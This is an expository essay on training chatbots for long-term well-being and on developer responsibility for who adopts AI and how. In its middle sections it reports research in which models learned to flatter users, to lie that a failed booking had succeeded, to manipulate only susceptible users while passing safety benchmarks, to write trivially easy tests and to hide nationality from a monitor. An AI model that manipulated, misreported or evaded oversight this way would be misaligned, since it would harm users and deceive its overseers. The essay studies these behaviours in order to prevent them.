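People also ask chatbots about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where a good result is harder to define and takes longer to appear. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and developers would keep using ordinary preference training for work such as coding and summarising.

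They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a sensible reply each time. But over several weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of individual replies would not reflect that.

The proposal addresses three questions that developers now settle by default. The first is when to measure success. Developers now mostly measure whether the user approves of the reply, while under the new mode they would measure whether the user later has less regret, thinks more clearly or has made progress towards a goal. The second is who counts. The current user's rating doesn't account for their partner and colleagues, so the mode would add limits on harm to others. The third is how the assistant should behave. The user could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator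 that thinks a problem through, or a coach that challenges them.

Critics could object that a company that trains for well-being imposes its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the assistant pushed back, and stay free to overrule it or leave. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to audit these too.

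This answer works well for individual replies but less well for the training behind them. A user can ignore a coach's advice but may not know that the company's measure of well-being gave too much weight to, say, staying in relationships. Publishing the objective, which Anderson and colleagues also recommend, would help. The people who most need a challenge may also be the least likely to choose one, which limits what an opt-in mode can achieve, but making it compulsory would bring back the charge of paternalism.

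### Feedback that is late and scarce

Even with an agreed measure of well-being, training a model on it would be hard. Suppose a user exchanges 30 messages with a coaching chatbot and answers a survey two weeks later. Researchers can't tell from the single score which replies helped, if any did, and most of what happened in those two weeks had nothing to do with the chatbot. They call this the credit-assignment problem.

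The noise can be large compared with the effect. To tell whether one version of a model is better than another, a developer needs roughly this many survey answers for each version:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference between the versions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. If one version raises life satisfaction by 0.1 on a ten-point scale and $\sigma$ is 2, then $n$ is about 6,300. A large company could collect that many answers to compare two finished models. But training has to compare a vast number of possible replies, and a rater can do each comparison in a minute.

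Many people won't answer the survey, as happened with the follow-up calls in the first Kenyan study. If the people who answer differ from the rest, training will fit the model to them.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get more frequent signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's account. The second is to train another model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third is to compare whole conversations by what people report later. The first two are still proxies, and a model can learn to satisfy them without helping anyone. So Anderson and colleagues would use follow-up surveys only for evaluation at first, and train on them only where researchers have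 validated the surveys.

### Models that learned to manipulate their users

The objections so far concern the quality of the signal. A more serious objection is that rewarding a model for its effects on people gives it an incentive to influence them, which is often easier than helping them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They repeatedly updated Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on its own conversations. The model learned harmful tactics within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use when users wanted to use drugs and would approve of the encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.

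In the therapy conversations, they also tried making only 2 per cent of users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. A simple calculation shows why. Say that honest advice earns +1 from 98 users in every hundred and −1 from the two susceptible ones, and harmful encouragement earns the reverse:

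| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 1.00 |

Training pushes the model towards the last policy, but average satisfaction rises by only 0.04, so someone watching the average would be unlikely to suspect a problem.

The usual remedies didn't work reliably. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and began to talk users out of booking instead. It asked one user whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

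No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues call one of their set-ups unrealistic. Most of the feedback was immediate, so the experiment is better evidence against training on users' approval than against training on how their lives go. The advice task comes closest to testing training on how their lives go, because users who took a harmful action had a good experience before they rated the chatbot, and then rated it more highly. The model learned to get more users to take that action by leaving out the risks.

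### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

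The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company followed the users' feedback. It adjusted the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the old version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum thread, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

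The episode shows that user approval can fail twice in the same release, first as a reward and then as a check on what the reward produced. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether thumbs-up data alone caused the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. If 2 per cent were as susceptible as Williams and colleagues' simulated users, that would be ten million people.

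OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when tests with users look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says it has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

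These are sensible aims, but the post describes what the company measures and gives no formula for what it trains on. OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People do return to useful sources, such as a good doctor's website, but they were also more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

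Even if a developer solved all these problems and could measure exactly how satisfied people were a year later, the measure might reward the wrong thing, because the system may have changed what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may instead learn to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and feels content.

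Their simplest formal example concerns Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this beforehand, so the first recommendation scores −100. Afterwards he enjoys such material, and each further recommendation scores +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Over $H$ steps, the total from showing him conspiracies is

$$-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)$$

From the third step on, a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment does better by converting him. Judging by a different version of Bob changes the answer without solving the problem:

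| Whose judgement counts | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Convert him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob at the end | Convert him, even if it has only one step |
| Bob at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Every possible Bob, who must be no worse off than without the system | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either rewarded influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the system often could not act. They place ordinary RLHF near the second row because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

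A shorter horizon removes the reward for converting Bob, but it favours clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Some harmful influence is rewarded only over a long horizon and some only over a short one, so a developer has to know which kind is likely before choosing a horizon.

The examples are deliberately simple and do not show how strongly real chatbots change people's values. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even without a complete theory of how to do it. But changing preferences limit hindsight training. Liang and colleagues treat a person's preferences as fixed, which is reasonable for someone who needs an 8K television. It is much less reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot what to believe or whether to forgive a parent, because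 the answer may change the standard that person later uses to judge it.

### Rewarding steps that a person approves

A different response is to stop rewarding results and reward steps that someone can see the point of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for everything that follows from it. An agent can therefore learn a plan that no human understands, including one that corrupts its own evaluation. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

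$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

In the ordinary sum, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. In MONA, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$ and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but must not look at what the step led to. The agent can still follow a long plan if the overseer can see why each step makes sense.

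In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received a reward when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, writing easy tests brought no extra reward from the programming step. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

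In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but emphasised the risks for an English teacher with the same figures. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

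Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scored the first step by how the decision turned out, and the hidden signals came back. They present this arrangement as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. It resembles hindsight simulation, where a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's answer and the result determines the score.

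The experiment shows that training on simulated outcomes is only as safe as the score applied to them, though it doesn't refute Liang and colleagues. In the shop, the score covered what mattered, namely whether the product was suitable and how much it cost. The loan score left out fairness, so a method that judged steps by their results would reward the model for being unfair.

MONA has the opposite weakness. It blocks schemes that need several steps, but flattery needs only one, and an overseer who enjoys it will approve. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix sycophancy. MONA also rules out good plans that nobody would have approved, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Because of this loss, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

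### What to train on and what to keep for evaluation

An outcome signal seems safer to train on if the standard is fixed before the conversation and the model can raise its score only by meeting that standard. Checks on whether a booking exists or a product has the required feature come close to satisfying both conditions. Reports of happiness a year later do not, because a model could also raise them by making people easier to please.

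| Signal | Best use on current evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check of a requirement fixed in advance | Training | The requirement leaves out something important |
| Simulated outcome of a short, well-defined task | Training, followed by trials with real people | Simulated people make fewer mistakes than real ones |
| Overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be | Training agents on long, high-stakes tasks | The overseer likes flattery or rejects a good plan |
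| Corrections in a user's next message | Training on format and visible errors | Users thank a model that has misled them |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | A small part of training, with separate tests for sycophancy | Flattery, or manipulation of a few users |
| Return visits | Monitoring only | Dependence looks like usefulness |
| Later regret, well-being or changes in belief | Evaluation | The system changes the standard people use |

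A signal is better evidence if developers use it only for evaluation. If a developer trains on a well-being survey and scores go up, the model may have improved people's lives or may have learned how to get better survey answers. A survey kept out of training can help distinguish the two. A company that tries several versions and releases the one with the best survey results is still optimising for the survey, but far more weakly than if it trained on the results, because it has only those few versions to choose from.

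Evidence about outcomes can still improve training if people interpret it first. Suppose a trial finds that many readers stop reading a list of possible causes at the first familiar one, and that fewer do so when the reply opens with the emergency. The developer can then reward replies that put urgent advice first. The reward applies to the text, so the model can't increase it by changing what patients later say about their health. Someone also has to understand why the new replies work, and that person can notice if the model starts telling everyone with a mild headache to go to hospital.

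This approach is slower than letting a model learn from millions of results, and it will miss some good advice whose benefits nobody can explain. Those drawbacks may be too great for a chatbot that helps people choose televisions. The approach is easier to justify for a chatbot that advises people on their health, relationships or beliefs, because a model that had learned to manage their reactions could do lasting harm before anyone noticed.

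## How far are developers responsible for who adopts a model and how they use it?

Better training improves a model's answers, but people who never use the model gain nothing from this, and those who use it gain different amounts. The total effect, $E = \sum_g N_g \, a_g \, \bar{e}_g$, separates these two sources of inequality by multiplying each group's size ($N_g$) by the share that adopts the model ($a_g$) and by the mean effect per adopter ($\bar{e}_g$).

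Suppose two groups of 100 people get equally good answers from a model. In group A, 60 people adopt the model and gain 2 units of benefit each. In group B, 20 people adopt it and gain 1 unit each, perhaps because they have less time to use it.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 120 | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| Better answers raise every adopter's gain by half | 180 | 30 | 150 | 210 |
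| Adoption doubles in group B | 120 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

Better answers help both groups but widen the gap between them. Someone who cares only about the total benefit would choose better answers, which add far more than wider adoption does, but someone who cares most about group B would choose wider adoption, which leaves that group with 40 units instead of 30.

Wider adoption is worthwhile only if the model helps the new users. If each adopter in group B lost 1 unit, doubling adoption would raise the group's loss from 20 to 40 units.

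### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. It was 64.3 per cent in Singapore and 33 per cent in the United States.

Microsoft (2026) had put use in the first quarter at 27.5 per cent in the North and 15.4 per cent in the South, so the gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points in three months. Use grew by about 5 per cent in both regions, which added more points in the North because it started higher.

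Income explains some of the difference in Claude use between countries. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that countries with 1 per cent higher GDP per person used Claude about 0.7 per cent more per working-age person. At that rate, a country with twice the GDP per person of another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much. But *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and found that the pattern does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

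Language also seems to affect how many people use AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) compares 147 countries and economies, some of which mainly use languages with little text for models to learn from. In those places, the share of people using AI was about 20 per cent lower than income, electricity, internet access and age would predict (for example, 8 per cent of people instead of 10 per cent). A comparison between countries can't prove that better language support would close the gap, but Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models' improvement in Asian languages.

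*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis et al., 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation. The gap may since have closed for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that the share of users with typically feminine first names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent by the middle of 2025. However, names indicate gender only roughly, and there can be large gaps in particular countries or jobs even when the worldwide average is balanced.

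People also use AI for different purposes, which affects how much each adopter gains. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) classified 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot from 2024. Schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries, while leisure use was more common in richer ones. Work is the most common purpose among Claude's users, but Anthropic (2026) also found that coursework use is highest in the poorest countries.

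In the early years of the internet, by contrast, more advantaged people spent more of their time online on productive tasks. The new pattern could mean adopters in poor countries gain more each, as long as the chatbot helps them learn and doesn't just finish their homework. Daepp and Slaughter also found that people in Asian and African countries used English far more than the number of English speakers there would suggest, especially where models handled the local languages badly. People who don't know English well are therefore likely to gain less, if they use the chatbot at all.

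### The same advice with opposite results

The clearest evidence that a model can help some adopters and harm others comes from Kenya. In 2023, Otis and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls and car washes. Four in five had never used generative AI. The researchers gave a random half access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, which they had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and gave the rest an online training guide.

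*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no significant average effect of the assistant on revenues or profits. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that every owner got a mix of generic and more specific suggestions. Weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic ones, by cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. One car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and a cybercafe rented out gaming accessories.

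A price cut can reduce profit. Say a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, earning 20 on each sale. If it lowers the price to 90, it earns only 10 per sale and has to sell twice as many to make the same profit.

The difference between the two groups is more certain than the figures for each group, which come from smaller samples. Owners in the comparison group also had a training guide, so the trial did not compare the assistant with no help.

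Graders who didn't know the business would probably have missed the problem, since advice that is sensible for one shop can ruin another. But an output-level target could still require the model to ask about costs before recommending a lower price. The researchers recommend giving such tools more information about each business and warning owners about tactics that reduce their profit margins.

Before the trial, a developer might reasonably have expected struggling business owners to gain from AI advice, because the weakest workers had often gained the most from AI on narrower tasks, such as drafting emails. Now that the trial is public, a company that sells an open-ended business adviser can foresee that struggling owners may lose money by following it. Under an expected-outcome target, the company would be accountable for that foreseeable risk.

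### The work of making a model usable

Even people who benefit from a model may have to do extra work first. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase for the burden on users when a system doesn't suit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information. They surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and could classify the complaints of 385.

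About 52 per cent reported cultural or language problems, such as a system that misunderstood their accent, and 43 per cent, including some of the same people, had trouble with slow replies or weak signals. Thirty-four per cent complained of wrong, misleading or unsourced answers, and only 14 per cent struggled with prompting.

Most users checked answers against another source, usually Google. Those who complained about unreliable answers checked more often than the rest (91.5 against 80.8 per cent). Users with connection problems checked slightly less often than others, perhaps because looking something up also requires a connection, though the difference could be due to chance.

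This extra work could explain why group B gains less than group A from equally good answers. If an answer saves two hours but the user spends one hour rewording the question and checking the reply, the net gain is one hour. The survey doesn't measure the size of this loss, because respondents reported which challenges or concerns they had, not how much time or money they lost to them. It also had no comparison group in a richer country, where users complain about wrong answers too.

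The respondents were mostly young, well-educated people who used AI daily. They were unlikely to include people who had given up on the tools as too much trouble. Oyemike and colleagues conclude that heavy use does not show that a model suits its users, since people may keep using a tool that suits them poorly if it is still worth the effort.

### How developers affect adoption

Developers make many decisions that influence who uses a model and for what:

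| Decision | How it can affect adoption and use |
|---|---|
| Price | A free version reaches people who can't pay, though often with a weaker model or fewer messages. In the Kenyan and Nigerian survey, 27 per cent of users had a paid version. |
| Languages | Poor support keeps some people away and leads others to write in English. |
| Defaults | An assistant inside an app that people already use reaches many who never looked for one. In the same survey, 58 per cent used Meta AI, which Meta builds into WhatsApp. |
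| Marketing | Advertising affects who hears of a product and what they trust it with. A chatbot that a company promotes as a health adviser will get more questions about symptoms. |
| Reliability | Failed or slow replies cost most where mobile data is expensive. |
| Refusals | People who can't get help with a harmless request may stop using the product or go to a rival. |

Other influences lie largely outside a developer's control. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, connectivity, skills, management and institutions among the constraints. Developers can design an app to work on a slow connection, but they can do little about a lack of electricity.

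### Does better behaviour speed up adoption?

Alignment work can change how quickly AI spreads. RLHF made language models easier and more pleasant to use, and some researchers worried that this had accelerated a dangerous technology. Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the work had been beneficial on balance, partly because it prepared researchers for harder alignment problems. He also thought that holding it back would only have delayed progress for a time and made change more abrupt once people discovered what the models could do.

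Critics replied that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success, which brought money and competitors into the field. They had good reason to count this as an effect of the research, even though nobody could see it in any single output of the model. How much it mattered depends on how soon someone would have built an equally popular chatbot by other means, and nobody can observe that.

Strictness can have the opposite effect. Suppose a strict model leads to one serious harm per thousand users, a more permissive one to two, and a careless rival to ten. If the permissive model loses 5 per cent of its users to the rival, the overall rate is $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 10 = 2.4$ per thousand. If the strict model loses a share $s$, the rate is

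$$(1 - s) \times 1 + s \times 10 = 1 + 9s$$

The strict model is better as long as it loses fewer than about 16 per cent of its users. If it loses 30 per cent, the rate rises to 3.7, and its developer would have done more good by refusing less.

This argument is convenient for any company that wants to relax its rules, so the company should have to produce evidence of how many users leave and what they do next. The users who leave may also differ from those who stay. If most of them wanted help with something harmful, their rate of harm with the rival could be well above ten per thousand, unless the rival refuses such requests too.

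### Satisfied users and costs to other people

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) uses a thought experiment to study competition between a system that pleases its users and one that tries to limit harm. A village has two genies. One always tells villagers that it has granted their wish and does whatever will make them believe it, while any harm falls on the rest of the village. The other asks questions, changes some wishes and refuses others. Villagers compare experiences and tend to move to whichever genie seems better.

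In simplified form, the careful genie's apparent advantage is

$$D(X) = W - k - (A + M)(1 - X)$$

$X$ is the share of villagers who already use the careful genie, and $k$ is the personal benefit a villager gives up by using it. $W$ is the value villagers place on the harm it spares others. $A$ measures how much villagers underrate the careful genie, and $M$ measures how much they overrate the pleasing one. Both mistakes shrink as more villagers use the careful genie and talk about what happened.

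With $W = 4$, $k = 1$, $A = 2$ and $M = 3$, the careful genie's advantage is zero when 40 per cent of villagers use it. At 20 per cent the advantage is −1, and people drift back to the genie that pleases them. At 60 per cent it is +1, and the careful genie will very probably take over.

If villagers don't care about harm to others, then $W = 0$ and the advantage is negative at every level of adoption. Talk can correct their false beliefs about the genies, but the pleasing genie still gives them more of what they want. A company therefore can't use its product's popularity as evidence of good outcomes when the harms fall on people who don't use it.

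Lewis-Sandy also finds that the careful genie's victory locks the village into a damaging system if the genie's idea of harm differs too much from the village's values or leaves out delayed harm.

The model relies on villagers eventually noticing that a wish has failed and telling one another. Chatbot users often don't learn that advice has failed or hear how it worked for others. Someone who raises prices on a chatbot's advice and loses customers may blame the economy, and most people's chatbot conversations are private. Published trials and incident reports could partly replace word of mouth. The pleasing genie is also a deliberate extreme, since real developers combine users' approval with other training signals and safeguards.

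### When is a developer responsible?

In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask when software developers share responsibility for what other people do with their work, and look mainly at the features of the software. Someone who writes a good compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, has little responsibility for what other programmers build with it. The makers of software that matches DNA samples have more, because it serves a particular purpose and handles sensitive data. For AI, they think the risk and the data are reasons to hold developers responsible, while its general purpose is a reason to hold them less responsible.

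They also argue that having less control over future users increases a developer's responsibility. A company that lets anyone download its model has chosen to give up control, so it should consider foreseeable misuse before the release. The argument seems backwards because people normally excuse those who couldn't have prevented something. That excuse does apply after the release, when it makes little sense to blame the company for failing to stop a particular user.

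The case for holding a developer responsible is strongest when it can both foresee a bad outcome and prevent it. If a developer knows that its assistant's advice harms struggling businesses, and can easily make the assistant ask about costs, it should. The case is weaker when the developer can only foresee the outcome, as when it knows that people without electricity won't benefit from its model but didn't cause the power cuts and can't end them.

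Contribution is harder to judge. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss interviews in which developers of open-source software for deepfakes (realistic fake videos of people) said that someone else would have written the software if they hadn't. This may be true, and it may mean that one developer's decision changed little. But if every developer could use this excuse, nobody would be responsible for harm that one of them had helped to cause.

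Profit by itself seems the weakest ground for holding developers responsible for how a model is used. An AI company that earns a subscription fee from a clinic isn't to blame for all the clinic's mistakes. However, earning money in a country is a good reason for the company to pay for tests with users there and for support in their languages.

Developers can object that users choose freely what to do with a model. The deepfake developers made a version of this objection when they called their software merely a tool. Taken literally, the objection would excuse the maker of any technology, however dangerous. It is more persuasive when users understand the risk and bear it themselves, as when someone ignores a clear warning. It is weaker for the Kenyan business owners, who chose to cut their prices but couldn't easily tell that the suggestion was a bad one for them. It doesn't apply to people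 harmed by someone else's use of a model, because they didn't choose that use.

Deployers often know the setting better than developers do. For instance, a hospital knows whether a nurse will see an urgent message, so it should take the blame if nobody reads it. But the developer may be the only party that can see the same fault in fifty hospitals, each of which could reasonably think its own case was bad luck.

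The worry about paternalism applies to some ways of influencing adoption more than others. A lower price or better Swahili gives people another option and leaves the choice to them. Refusing to advise business owners whose profits are low would restrict their choices and deny help to those who could have used it well. Asking owners about their costs before advising them is a much smaller imposition.

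A company might also say that reducing inequality between countries isn't its job. This objection has some force, because nobody elected the company to decide which groups deserve the most help. OpenAI raises a similar concern about models that would act on the company's own idea of the social good. But a company can't avoid influencing adoption, since it has to choose a price and which languages to support, and if it ignores the effects of those choices, it is still deciding who benefits.

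A sensible division is to hold developers responsible for harm that they can foresee and reasonably reduce, and for making the product work in the places where they sell it. Bringing useful technology to everyone else is mainly a task for governments, which can tax and build infrastructure, and which answer to voters. A person who never adopts a model is usually no worse off than before it existed, unless others use it to compete with them or a public service becomes available only through it. In the second case, the institution that removed the alternative is mainly responsible.

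### Duties to disclose and evaluate

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose a narrower set of duties. They distinguish deployers from providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others. What counts as fair depends on the setting, so they don't think a provider can guarantee fair results in uses it knows little about. They propose that providers should instead investigate how their development decisions affect fairness later on, and disclose which deployers they supply.

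Trying to remove bias from a model for every purpose can backfire. For example, a model trained to avoid racist language may be unable to help researchers find old property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house.

Disclosing the supply chain would make it easier to find the source of a fault. Without disclosure, the provider and the deployer can blame each other. Disclosure would also show when many institutions rely on the same model. If employers, landlords and colleges all use the same biased model, a person may face that bias repeatedly, but an audit of any single institution would find only one unfair decision.

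Deployers, in turn, would disclose what they use a model for, how they personalise it and which social groups their users belong to. They would also test the model before and after release. But a database that recorded which users are non-citizens or gay could expose them to surveillance, so Raman and colleagues suggest limiting what organisations collect and who can see it.

These duties are a reasonable minimum for a provider that only supplies a model to others, and Raman and colleagues limit their argument about providers to that case. The same duties would be too light for a company that also runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT and can change the interface, the price and the model's instructions.

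Disclosure is also only a first step, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. If a company discovers that its assistant harms one group and publishes the finding, people in that group may never read it. Once it knows about the harm, the company needs to change the product or explain why it can't.

### How the law divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act also separates providers from deployers. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of the system's intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become responsible for the provider's duties.

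The intended purpose depends partly on what the provider writes in its instructions and advertising, so marketing can affect the provider's legal duties. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they include a duty to give technical information to companies that build on those models.

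Some American states require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws focus on severe dangers, such as a loss of control over a model. Shopkeepers' losses after bad advice from a model would not count, even if many shopkeepers were affected.

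Product liability law can cover harm to individuals. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

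The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in California after his death, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In its November 2025 response, the company argued as part of its defense that any harm came at least partly from the boy's misuse of its product, which it could not have foreseen. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

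## Can systems that each meet their specification still harm society?

People could end up worse off even if every model met its output-level target, because some harms from AI may build up from millions of acceptable outputs or from interactions among many systems. These harms may not trace back to a particular conversation, which a lawsuit over a chatbot needs.

Großmann argues that a whole can be misaligned even when its parts are aligned. Aligned systems may behave badly as a group, and a well-behaved group may still do damage when it interacts with people and institutions. He concludes that developers and institutions would have to establish alignment again at each level.

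This is true of some standards and false of others. If no agent in a group ever writes a racial slur, the group never writes one either. Limits on a total behave differently. Suppose that $n$ people each send at most $k$ requests a month to an office that can handle $K$. The office can be sure of coping only if

$$n k \le K$$

A limit of one request per person protects an office that can handle 1,000 requests as long as no more than 1,000 people write in. The 1,001st request exceeds the office's capacity, but nobody could tell that by reading it.

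### Cheap requests and slow offices

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) points out that public offices can manage their workload because commenting on a regulation, appealing against a decision or asking for records takes effort, so most people rarely do it. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. A language model lets one person write any number of different, plausible requests with almost no effort, and agencies often must process them by law.

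Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a congestion game, in which each person does best by sending more and everyone ends up with a slower service. Suppose 800 people write to an office that can read 1,000 letters a month. If each sends one, staff read them all. If each sends ten, staff can read only an eighth of the 8,000 letters. Someone who sends ten then has about a 74 per cent chance that staff read at least one, but would have only a 12.5 per cent chance if they went back to sending one. So nobody gains by cutting back alone, even though staff read nothing from about a quarter of the people.

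Checking identities would stop one person from posing as hundreds, but officials might still misread what the public wants, even if every letter were honest. In a draft titled *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. That sign becomes less reliable once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute.

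US federal courts may be an early example of overload. They can't turn cases away when they are busy, and only Congress can create more judgeships. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11 per cent of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but by the 2025 fiscal year 16.8 per cent did. The share rose in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, but not in patent or securities cases.

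These cases also created more work for courts. By the second quarter of 2025, they were recording 158 per cent more filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases than before capable language models arrived. AI-detection software flagged 18 per cent of a sample of complaints from early 2026, compared with one in 800 from the earlier period. *The New Pro Se* found almost the same rise in self-representation, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, but it covers the same courts, so it adds little independent evidence.

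Everyone got access to these tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Shah and Levy do not claim to show that AI caused the rise. A sceptic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* blames economic hardship for part of the rise and notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013. The recent growth looks much larger. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed the same, a rise in share from 11 to 16.8 per cent would mean about 63 per cent more self-represented cases. But hardship would also produce more debt and foreclosure cases, so the pattern across case types fits both explanations.

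Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

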